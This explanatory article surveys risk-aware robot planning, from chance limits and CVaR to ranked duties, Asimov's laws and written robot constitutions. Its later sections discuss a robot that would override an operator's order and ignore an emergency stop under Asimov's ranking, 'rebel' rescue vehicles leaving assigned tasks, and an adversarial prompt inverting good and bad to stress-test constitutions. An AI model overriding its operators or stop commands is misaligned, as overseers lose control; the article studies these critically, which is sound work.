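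The routes performed better in simulations than the method guarantees. On a symmetrical map small enough to solve exactly, the routes for six robots were nearly as good as the best possible ones. On maps of 65 sites, teams of one to five robots achieved a large share of an upper limit on the possible value. Routes for 25 robots on a map of 900 sites took about an hour to compute. However, the model assumes that robots survive or fail independently, which would be false in an aftershock across the whole area. The method also doesn't revise the remaining routes when a robot is destroyed.

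A survival requirement for each robot also permits more losses than it may seem to. If 25 robots each have exactly a 95% chance of returning, the team loses 1.25 robots per mission on average, and all of them return only 28% of the time. An owner who wants the whole team back needs to limit the chance of losing any robot, not just the chance of losing each one.

### When the robot is unsure of its situation

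A robot in thick smoke may not know whether the floor ahead is sound. Its planner then works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible situation, and updates that belief with every sensor reading. The limit applies to the chance of failure as judged from the starting belief b₀:

maximise V(b₀) subject to P(failure at any step | b₀) ≤ Δ

where V(b₀) is the expected value of the plan. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, worked out how to calculate this chance of failure, which they call execution risk, and built a search for the best plan within the limit.

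Moss and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate three things from a belief: the value of carrying on, the most promising actions and the chance of failure. The planner uses these estimates to search through possible futures. In a simulated task, a robot had to find a point on a line with noisy sensors and stop there. With the chance of failure limited to 1%, it failed in about 1% of 100 runs. When the planner used a penalty for failure instead of a limit, the researchers had to try penalties from 10 to 1,000 points, and none gave a better balance of failures and rewards. A hundred runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%, since one more failure would double it.

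A limit that the planner checks only at the start can lead to strange behaviour later. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must choose between two tunnels while keeping its expected cost to 5 or less. Tunnel A offers more reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly clear. A sensor reading then raises the probability of rocks in tunnel A to 0.8, which raises the expected cost of entering it to 8. The best plan under the original limit still enters tunnel A, because the expected cost averaged over all the readings the rover might have received is still 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

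Their limits apply to average costs, but if each loss counts as a cost of 1, the average cost is the chance of loss. The same effect appears in the rescue example, where continuing after the roof creaks scores 0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 14 with no penalty for loss, and turning back scores 0. A robot that always continues is lost on exactly 25% of trips, so under a 25% limit the planner lets it continue even after a creak, when its chance of destruction is 85%.

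Such a planner can also meet the limit on average by choosing routes at random. Under a limit of 10%, it could send the robot into the corridor on one trip in four and the long way on the rest, since 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.10. This scores 65.75 on average, compared with 64 for always taking the long way, but on each corridor trip the robot faces a 25% chance of loss, which the owner had meant to rule out.

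Ho and colleagues fix this by checking the limit again at every belief the robot may reach, counting costs already incurred. The rover then avoids tunnel A, and the robot turns back when the roof creaks. They also proved that, if any plan satisfies these stricter limits, one of the best plans involves no random choices. In their tests, the rewards were competitive with those of the ordinary method.

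A planner that replans on the way needs to count the risk the robot has already taken. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, give the example of a racetrack with two sharp curves. Taking a curve fast carries a 10% chance of crashing, taking it slowly carries none, and the limit for the whole track is 10%. The planner uses the full 10% on the first curve. If the car survives and the planner replans with a new 10% limit, it takes the second curve fast too, and the total chance of a crash becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

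Huang and colleagues instead keep a risk budget. After each action the planner subtracts the risk it has taken, even if nothing went wrong, so the car has to take the next curve slowly. Every plan must also leave enough in the budget for an emergency stop, which the vehicle makes as soon as no other plan fits. With a risk limit of 1%, this planner collided 10 times in 1,000 simulated encounters with a vehicle turning left at a junction. A more optimistic planner without a budget collided 15 times, a difference that could be chance. They also ran their planner on a real truck in virtual traffic. When a virtual truck turned, the planner used most of its budget at the turning point, as risk allocation would suggest.

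### Objections to limits

Critics say the limit is as arbitrary as the penalty it replaces. *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* notes that people set the limit by hand. Sometimes they can base it on experience. For one of their tests, Huang and colleagues chose a limit of one in a million, which they equate to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards. Mine rescue has no comparable record, but the owners of the rescue robot don't need an exact figure, because every limit from 5% to just under 25% gives the same route.

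The paper also points out that a plan within the limit need not be the safest one. The limit alone does not reward the planner for reducing the risk further. Huang and colleagues' planner collided in 1.0% of trials under a limit of 1%, and they suggest that it took as much risk as the limit allowed. At a limit of 25%, the rescue robot takes the short corridor. An owner can prevent this by keeping a penalty alongside the limit. With the original penalty of 60, the robot takes the long way even when the limit would permit the corridor.

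A limit on probability also ignores how bad the event is. A robot that stalls where rescuers can later dig it out counts the same as one that blocks the worker's only exit. Setting a separate limit for each event helps, as in the flight to Bedford, and a limit on the average of the worst cases accounts for severity directly. Separate limits also suit people who refuse to put a value on a life. Suppose again that the long way has a one-in-a-thousand chance of igniting gas and killing the worker. A limit of one in ten thousand on that event rules out the long way. But the 10% limit on losing the robot has already ruled out the corridor, so the robot stays out and the worker gets no air.

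The strict cutoff of a limit is harder to defend. Suppose the rescue had another route with an 11% chance of losing the robot and an 89% chance of a clean delivery. A 10% limit would reject it in favour of the long way, which delivers the air only 65% of the time. The limit also does not change with the stakes. If two workers were trapped and every delivery counted double, a planner with a penalty of 60 would switch to the short corridor, which would score 127 against 125 for the long way, but a planner with a 10% limit would not switch. A person can raise the limit for a particular mission, but to decide whether 11% is worth it they have to weigh the robot against the delivery, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

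A strict limit may rule out every plan. Jorgensen and colleagues can check for this before planning with a standard shortest-path calculation. Moss and colleagues instead let the threshold rise during the search, so that at least one action is always available. In the line-finding task, a version with a fixed 1% threshold failed in 66% of runs. They attribute this to the fixed threshold, which did not account for how the robot's actions turned out, but they concede that an adjustable threshold may also miss its target.

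Huang and colleagues' emergency stop works because their model treats a stationary truck as safe. A robot that stops under a failing roof is still in danger, so it would have to reserve enough of its risk budget for the way back out.

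## Judging a plan by its worst outcomes

Two plans can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm when they fail. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which the same three conditions lead to different costs under each plan.

| Probability | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 billion |

Suppose a planner excludes the worst 30% of outcomes, by probability, and compares plans by the highest cost that remains. Plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 1.99, so the planner picks B. This score, called value at risk, is closely related to a limit on the chance of loss, and neither measures how bad a failure is.

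An average accounts for severity, but a rare disaster may barely change it when most outcomes are ordinary. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. They also reject planning only for the worst case, because a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the average result over a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth. If α is the share, then

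CVaR_α = (1/α) × sum of P(outcome) × U(outcome)

where the sum starts with the worst outcome and works upwards until the probabilities add up to α. If the last outcome would take the total past α, only part of its probability counts. Papers label the level in two ways, so a level of 0.1 in one and 0.9 in another may both mean the worst tenth.

In the rescue, the short corridor destroys the robot on a quarter of trips, so the worst tenth of its outcomes are all losses and average −60. The worst tenth for the long way are half losses and half late returns, so they average (0.05 × −60 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.10 = −30. Staying out always scores 0.

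| Share of cases | Short corridor | Long way round | Stay out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | −60 | −30 | 0 | Stay out |
| Worst third | −25 | −9 | 0 | Stay out |
| Worst half | 12 | 22 | 0 | Long way round |
| All cases | 56 | 61 | 0 | Long way round |

The robot switches to the long way once the share passes about 39%, when successful deliveries begin to outweigh the losses. The short corridor is not the best choice at any share.

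Planners often use an equivalent formula that doesn't require sorting the outcomes:

CVaR_α = max over z of [ z − (1/α) × average of max(0, z − U) ]

For the worst tenth of outcomes on the long way, the best z is 0, which gives 0 − (0.05 × 60) / 0.10 = −30 again. An optimiser can search for z and the route at the same time. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of these methods, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note that if the rest of the problem is linear, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

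### Six axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone borrowed their approach from finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner leave a deposit, ρ(Z), to cover the robot's uncertain cost in money, Z. They argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy six axioms.

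| Axiom | Requirement | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A fixed fee of $100 per mission adds exactly $100 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Counting repair costs in cents multiplies the figure by 100 |
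| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If Z and Z′ rise and fall together, ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots that always fail together get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Two jobs that cost 1 or 10 with equal chances need the same deposit, even if one goes badly in rain and the other in sun |

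The measures that satisfy all six are called distortion risk metrics. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs over different shares. The ordinary average and the worst case both belong to this class. A designer could also give half the weight to the worst tenth and half to the average over all cases. The long way would then score 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 61 = 15.5 and the short corridor −2, so the robot would take the long way. It would keep doing so until the worst tenth had about two-thirds of the weight.

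Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms also equals the worst average over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the planner estimates. On the long way, the worst of these distributions raises the chance of loss from 5% to 50% and gives the other 50% to returning too late, which again averages −30. A planner that uses CVaR therefore has some protection if it underestimates a danger.

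Several common measures violate the axioms. One adds the variance of the cost to its average. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability to one whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same conditions. The first never has a higher cost, yet it scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so the robot picks the second. The first scores worse because its one better outcome increases the variance by more than it lowers the average.

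Value at risk violates subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of being destroyed. If a deposit only has to cover losses in 95% of cases, neither robot needs one on its own. But the chance of losing at least one robot is 7.84%, so the pair needs a deposit of one whole robot. Under CVaR for the worst 5%, the deposit is 0.8 of a robot for each alone and about 1.03 for the pair. Another measure, entropic risk, has been popular in control theory but violates positive homogeneity, so switching from dollars to cents can change which plan looks safer.

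Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about two of their own axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Both concern spreading risk across separate tasks, but a humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its eyes on a target can't do one without the other. Treating risk as a deposit also suits repair bills better than the death of the trapped worker, which no owner can cover with money.

### Contradictions over several steps

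A measure that works well for one decision can lead to inconsistent choices over several. Suppose that in another version of the rescue, the robot reaches a junction and finds the passage beyond it open or blocked, with equal probability. If the passage is open, the robot has a 50% chance of a clean delivery, a 25% chance of a delivery with damage and a 25% chance of being destroyed. If it is blocked, the robot can only push a radio through a gap, which is worth 10 points. The planner judges every plan by the worst half of its outcomes.

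At the junction, the worst half of outcomes from continuing through the open passage averages (0.25 × −60 + 0.25 × 80) / 0.5 = 10, and delivering the radio also scores 10. Either is better than turning back, which scores 0. At the mine entrance, the worst half of all trips consists of the 12.5% that end in a loss and 37.5% that end with the radio, and it averages (0.125 × −60 + 0.375 × 10) / 0.5 = −7.5. The robot therefore stays out, even though going on would be worthwhile whatever it found at the junction.

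The contradiction arises because the two calculations include different cases. At the junction, the worst half includes damaged deliveries, which make up for the losses. At the entrance, it includes the radio trips instead.

Majumdar and Pavone call the missing property time consistency. It requires that if one plan will look less risky than another in every situation the robot could be in at the next step, it also looks less risky now. They note that violating it can also lead a robot to seek losses on purpose, much like the rover that drives into rocks under a limit on average cost.

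The remedy is to apply the measure one step at a time, working backwards:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + CVaR_α of V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with the average over the worst share in place of the ordinary average. At the junction both branches are worth 10, so the entrance is also worth 10 and the robot sets out. The method also captures the value of warnings. In the earlier example of the creaking roof, averaging over the worst half at every step makes carrying on under a quiet roof worth 74 and turning back from a creaking one worth 0. The roof creaks on a quarter of trips, so those trips make up half of the worst half. The corridor is therefore worth 37, the average of 74 and 0, compared with 22 for the long way.

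Step-by-step planning can be extremely cautious. Suppose a robot is destroyed only if three one-in-ten misfortunes happen in a row. A planner that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step treats the robot's destruction as certain, though its probability is one in a thousand. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend this nested, step-by-step approach, but they concede that it is harder to interpret than a single measure of the total cost.

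### Off-road robots that use CVaR

In their survey, Akella and colleagues describe a system that competed in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground robots run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The planner divides the ground into cells and estimates a range of possible hazard for each one, based on slopes, drops, obstacles and sensor error. It replaces each range with its CVaR to make a risk map, searches the map for a route, and then plans the robot's movements along that route under CVaR limits. In simulation, a more cautious setting produced longer routes with less risk. The final course included narrow offices, where a map with overly wide safety margins leaves no way through, and a low cave opening where the floor is hard to tell from the ceiling. Akella and colleagues report what the system did there but don't compare it with a planner that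 lacked CVaR.

Newer planners combine CVaR with learned predictions. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, trained a model on 8,808 simulated drives to predict how a wheeled vehicle and its steering controller will actually move along a given path. At each planning step, the planner predicts 30 runs along each of 100 candidate paths. A run succeeds if the vehicle stays within a metre of the path and completes at least 80% of it. The planner keeps the paths on which at least 80% of runs succeed. It ranks them by the remaining distance to the goal and by the average of the worst tenth of runs, for sideways error and for lack of progress.

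If no path qualifies, the planner lowers the required success rate, but not below a fixed minimum. If no path meets that minimum, the planner returns "no-go" and generates new candidate paths. This fallback is useful for a robot working alone, but it doesn't call a person.

Mundane and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated terrains, with 50 trials on each. With it, the vehicle got stuck or tipped over in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with 26% to 46% for one existing planner and 34% to 48% for another. The three planners also differ in how they predict motion, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from CVaR.

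*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of CVaR. Its system drives a full-size all-terrain vehicle and learns from about four hours of expert driving. It predicts a distribution of costs for each patch of ground, which CVaR turns into a single cost. That cost rises steeply with the level of caution where the prediction is uncertain, and hardly changes where it is more certain.

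The planner also gradually becomes more cautious above one set speed and less cautious below another. This is meant to protect a fast vehicle and keep a slow one from getting stuck because it is too cautious. But a robot in a mine may be slow because the ground is dangerous, and the same rule would make it accept more risk there.

The vehicle drove a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. A safety operator stepped in when a collision was imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

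| Version | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| With CVaR that adapts to speed | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |

The version with CVaR was about 6% slower. One obstacle was a set of traffic cones, which the system had never encountered in training. Without CVaR, the planner chose a path through the cones. With CVaR, the planner penalized that path for its uncertainty about the cones, enough that the vehicle went around them through the grass. Two collisions on one course are too few to estimate how often CVaR would prevent a collision.

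### Planning for the worst case

As the chosen share shrinks, CVaR approaches the single worst outcome. In the rescue, both routes score −60 once the share is 5% or less. A planner that scores routes only by their worst case would give the long way −60 even if the robot were destroyed there only once in a million trips, so the robot would always stay out. Worst-case planning is useful when the worst case has a limit that the robot can plan around.

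Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, use the top speed of moving obstacles as such a limit. Their planner guides a drone through unfamiliar spaces. It predicts where obstacles will go to help choose a route, but its safety guarantee doesn't depend on those predictions. The planner divides the next stretch of flight into short intervals of length dt, numbered from n = 0, and treats each obstacle as a box that grows from one interval to the next. Along each axis, half the width of the box is

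estimated half-width of obstacle + v_max × (n + 1) × dt + ε + half-width of drone

where v_max is the obstacle's top speed and ε is an allowance for errors in its estimated position. The planner then looks for a smooth path that stays outside the boxes during every interval. Each piece of the path is a Bézier curve, which can't leave the region spanned by its four control points. Keeping those four points in free space therefore keeps the drone clear at every moment of the interval. Some earlier planners enlarged each obstacle by the distance it could travel during the whole plan, which forced longer detours.

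Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone can't hit a moving obstacle before the end of its current plan, given five assumptions:

- No obstacle exceeds the assumed top speed.
- Errors in estimated positions stay within ε.
- The drone never underestimates an obstacle's size.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking is in space it has not yet observed.

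A large enough ε can also allow for some errors in size and in following the path. The proof depends on the other assumptions as well as on how fast obstacles could move, although Kondo says in New Atlas' *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* that the planner needs to know only that speed.

The guarantee also lasts only until the plan ends. If the drone can't find a new path in time, it finishes the old one and hovers, and an obstacle may then drift into it. Kondo and colleagues describe a lasting guarantee in cluttered spaces as an open problem.

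In simulation, when the planner was given the obstacles' true positions, it reached the goal without a collision in all ten runs at each of three difficulty levels. The hardest level had 200 obstacles, about 130 of them moving. When the planner relied on a simulated depth camera instead, it succeeded with its best settings in 80%, 60% and 40% of runs as the difficulty rose. It failed mainly because the drone detected moving obstacles too late.

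A real drone then made twelve flights among moving obstacles without a collision. The planner assumed a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, and the wheeled platform in the tests moved at about 0.5. On one flight, the drone began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The proof doesn't cover an obstacle that the drone has mapped but not yet recognised as moving.

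The damage from an unstable mine roof is harder to limit in this way. A planner can work out where a slab might land, but if the slab hangs over the only corridor, the worst case is that it hits the robot.

### Choosing the share and knowing the tail

Someone has to choose how large the worst share is, and the choice can look as arbitrary as choosing a penalty or a limit. Akella and colleagues let the user set the level of risk and say that which measure is best for a given problem is an open question. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same kind of task. In the rescue, the owners only have to decide whether the share is above or below 39%.

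That threshold is uncomfortable because few people would call 39% of cases the worst ones. Using the worst tenth is more natural, but it keeps the robot outside, which leaves the worker without air for certain. It also leaves out the 65 trips in every 100 on which the long way delivers the air. Giving some weight to the average includes those trips, but the owners must then choose that weight as well as the threshold.

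A more basic objection from defenders of expected value is that utilities already reflect how much someone dislikes a bad result, so applying CVaR to them counts the same caution twice. A planner that uses the worst tenth of outcomes would override the preferences of someone whose own answers rated the long way as equal to a certain 61 points. The objection is weaker when the planner applies CVaR to physical quantities such as sideways error, as Mundane and colleagues do, because these don't already include an attitude to risk.

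The worst cases are also the ones a robot has the least information about. Mundane and colleagues' planner predicts 30 runs per path, so the worst tenth is three runs. If a path destroyed the robot 5% of the time, about one in five sets of 30 independent runs would include no loss. A planner would have to simulate 3,000 runs for the worst hundredth to contain 30.

More runs help only if the model can predict the disaster at all. CVaR for the worst tenth allows for a danger that is up to ten times as likely as estimated, but it still ignores a danger to which the model gives zero probability. In a separate test of 650 simulated drives, Mundane and colleagues' model approved four paths on which the vehicle then failed. All 30 predicted runs had succeeded for each of these paths, so even the worst three gave no reason to reject it. The traffic cone case turned out better because Triest and colleagues'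 system was unsure about the cones, and CVaR could take that uncertainty into account.

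## Ranking duties before counting risks

A planner that judges routes by their worst tenth of outcomes keeps the robot outside and leaves the trapped worker without air. A planner that maximises expected value does the same once the penalty for losing the robot exceeds 1,280 points. Some people would reject both results because they don't accept that losing a machine can ever outweigh a person's life. They would rank the robot's duties instead of adding up its risks. Under a strict ranking, the planner compares actions on the most important duty and uses the next duty only to break ties.

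One practical argument for a ranking is that a badly chosen number can't reverse it. Some driving formulas score crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Ranking crash avoidance above progress would have prevented this, but it would also keep the car parked permanently, since every trip carries some risk of a crash.

### The Three Laws and "Runaround"

The best-known ranking of a robot's duties is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he introduced in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others.

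In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive, from a pool whose surroundings could destroy a robot. One of the men gives the order casually, so it has little force. Speedy's makers have also strengthened its Third Law, which tells it to protect itself, because the robot was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong drive for self-protection balance, and Speedy runs around the pool in circles. It stops only when one of the men walks into danger and the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, overrides everything else. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the story to illustrate the tension between safety and performance in robotics.

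A strict ranking would not have produced the circle. Obedience ranks above survival, so Speedy would have gone straight to the pool, even if that destroyed it. The laws in the story behave more like forces of varying strength. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 10, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 40 divided by the distance in metres. The push is stronger than the pull within 4 metres of the pool and weaker beyond that, so the robot stays 4 metres away, where it gets no selenium and is still in some danger. A planner that compared whole trips would also avoid the circle, because endless circling is worse than either fetching the selenium or going home.

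The laws need some interpretation before they can be applied to the invented rescue, because they don't mention probability. Read strictly, they permit no action, since every action, including staying out, leaves some chance that the worker dies. The natural reading is that the robot should do whatever gives the worker the best chance. It would then take the short corridor (0.75 against 0.65), whatever the robot costs to replace, as it did under Kolobov and colleagues' infinite penalty. Its own survival would matter only if the two chances were equal.

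The ranking also affects who is in charge. If the operator ordered the robot to take the long way, to save the robot for a second attempt, a robot that put the worker first would take the corridor anyway. For the same reason, it would ignore a command to stop, which the ISO standard on emergency stops requires it to obey. Asimov's ranking is therefore a poor guide for engineers on this point, even if they agree that people matter more than robots.

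### A robot that simulates its options

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot that could put itself at risk to protect another robot. Before it moves, a program called a "consequence engine" simulates each possible action. Winfield's blog post about the same work, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), explains the engine with a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight ahead or turn right.

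The engine works in four steps:

1. It simulates every available action and predicts what will happen to the robot and to the person.
2. It scores the danger to each of them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, give the example of 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
3. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on only the actions that are least harmful to the person.
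4. The robot chooses among these actions in its usual way, for example by picking the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Using those scores, the thought experiment looks like this.

| Action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |

The person's scores differ, so the engine lets through only the right turn. The robot risks a collision because that is better for her than a fall. If she were nowhere near the hole or the robot, all her scores would be 0, and the engine would let through every action except going straight ahead into the hole.

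Read literally, the rule can let the robot move into the hole. Suppose the person stands safely to the right of the robot, so that only a right turn could hurt her. Her scores are then 0, 0, 0 and 4. Because they differ, the engine lets through all three actions that leave her unharmed, including one that takes the robot into the hole. Dennis and colleagues later rewrote the engine to filter the actions for harm to people first, then filter the remaining ones for harm to robots. That version would reject the move into the hole, and it is a fully strict ranking.

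Winfield's team tested the original engine on e-pucks, which are small, simple wheeled robots. One robot carried the engine and another stood in for the person. The researchers told the first robot where the virtual hole was, but the second could not detect it and drove straight towards it. The first robot left its own route and moved towards the second, triggering its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. Winfield reports that this worked in every run, but the post doesn't give the number of runs.

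The team then added a second robot in danger, placed so that the rescuer would detect both at about the same time. They gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

| Result | Runs out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

In the 14 runs where the rescuer saved neither robot, it had time to save at least one. It started towards one, detected the other, turned towards that one and arrived too late for both. Winfield calls this dithering. Like Speedy's circling, it comes from choosing again at every moment without considering what the robot has already started. A robot that picked one of the two at random and kept going would probably have saved at least one in most of those runs.

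The experiment is a proof of principle with toy-sized robots and a hole that couldn't hurt anyone. Winfield does not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept. The engine depends entirely on which outcomes its designers score as bad, and a small change can make it act against the person it should protect.

### When weights can imitate a ranking

Dennis and colleagues report that the e-pucks' controller scored each action with a weighted sum of its effects, such as closeness to the goal, danger to the robot and danger to the others, and chose the action with the highest score. The controller did not run the if-then rule, but they add that suitable weights can let a higher duty veto lower ones, as a strict ranking does.

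How large the weights have to be depends on how close the options are. In the invented rescue, let W be the value of getting air to the worker and L the penalty for losing the robot, and ignore damage. The corridor is better than the long way when

0.75W − 0.25L > 0.65W − 0.05L

which means that W must be more than 2L. If the corridor improved the worker's chances by only 0.1 percentage points, with the same risk to the robot, W would have to be more than 200L. Any particular list of actions has some weight that gives the same choice as the ranking. No single weight works for every possible list, because the difference between two routes can be as small as one likes.

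A ranking is easier to check than a set of weights. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the case on a 5 by 5 grid and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program. It confirmed that if the robot detected a person in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell into the hole. However, the proof doesn't cover the situation that caused the dithering, because on this grid the robot never had to choose between the two people. Whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and one of them, so it could reach only the other.

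### Duties, promises and rescues on a grid

Ranking people above the robot doesn't settle what the robot owes the person it was sent to save. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle that may come across other victims on the way. The paper calls a vehicle a rebel if it departs from its assigned task for moral reasons.

| Design | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones as a duty | Protects the assigned rescue |
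|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Utilitarian" here means judging an action by its results, and "deontic" means following duties. The designs that stop for other victims use this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

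The vehicle compares its current utility with its utility just after picking up the extra victim. If the victim is four clear squares away, the vehicle gains 50 points for carrying someone and loses 4 for time, so it makes the detour. The utilitarian-deontic design also requires the victim to be outside any hazard zone. The dutiful design adds a requirement that the vehicle can still reach its assigned victim in time, and it allows only one extra rescue per mission.

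In the paper's example, a person sends the vehicle to rescue John. It could stop for Sheila on the way, but John would die before it arrived. Both the utilitarian and the utilitarian-deontic vehicles stop for Sheila, and the utilitarian-deontic one takes a path without hazards. The dutiful vehicle avoids the hazards, goes to John first, and picks up another victim, Max, on the way back.

The formula favors Sheila over John partly because it covers only part of the mission. It stops when the vehicle picks Sheila up, before John's deadline, so his death doesn't count against the detour. A planner that followed the mission to its end would include his death. But apart from differences in time and hazards, it would score saving Sheila and losing John about the same as saving John and losing Sheila, because the formula gives no extra weight to the person the vehicle was sent for. A designer who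 wants the vehicle to keep its promise has to add either such a weight or a rule.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each design on the same 1,000 random maps, all 20-by-20 grids with five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle had to pick up a victim within 45 time units, could carry two people at once and could stop for victims within five squares. In one version of the test, entering a hazard square took 6 time units instead of 1. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as breaking a rule.

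With the time penalty, the deontic vehicle rescued its assigned victim on 81.3% of maps, compared with 72.6% for the amoral one, because detours around the hazards were often quicker than the direct route. The dutiful vehicle did about as well as the deontic one, at 81.2%, and rescued the most people overall. The utilitarian vehicle rescued many more people than the amoral one but was the least likely to rescue its assigned victim.

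Without the penalty, the order changed.

| Design | Assigned victim rescued, no time penalty |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% |

The amoral vehicle now saved its assigned victim every time, while the deontic vehicle failed to save almost one in five because of its duty to avoid hazards. Hazards in this simulation cannot damage or destroy the vehicle, so without the time penalty they were harmless. A duty to stay out of danger is useful when it reflects a real risk, but people can die because of it when the risk is absent or much smaller than the designer assumed.

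Without the penalty, the dutiful vehicle saved its assigned victim on about 30 more maps in every hundred than the utilitarian-deontic vehicle did. It also saved more people in total, 1.54 per map compared with 1.36. This may be partly because the dutiful vehicle was limited to one extra rescue, while the utilitarian-deontic vehicle had no such limit.

The simulation uses a small grid with simple rules and leaves out the chance that the vehicle will be damaged or lost. On the grid, the vehicle can determine whether it will still reach John in time. In a mine with an unstable roof, it could only estimate the probability, and somebody would have to decide how high that probability must be.

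### Written rules for robots

For a long time, rules such as Asimov's were hard to put into a robot. Sermanet and colleagues quote roboticists who complained in 2009 that the laws "are in English". Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, can now interpret both camera images and written instructions, so a designer can write rules in plain language in the model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call such a list a robot constitution.

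They generated most of their constitutions from photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as putting a chainsaw on the dining table, and an image model edited the photograph to match. The language model then wrote possible roles for the robot, good and bad instructions for each role, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

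This produced far too many rules, so a program went through them one by one and added a rule to the constitution only if nothing there already covered it and it didn't create an ethical conflict. The language model also amended the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule would give a bad result and rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, a robot that may never injure a human being could not perform life-saving surgery, so the amended First Law allows the least harmful option.

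To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions based on the altered pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model reads a constitution and decides whether an instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments of whether the instruction is undesirable. The team tested 339 constitutions in a normal mode, where the model answered as usual, and an adversary mode, where the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. The adversary mode tested whether the rules would help if something had corrupted the model.

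| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
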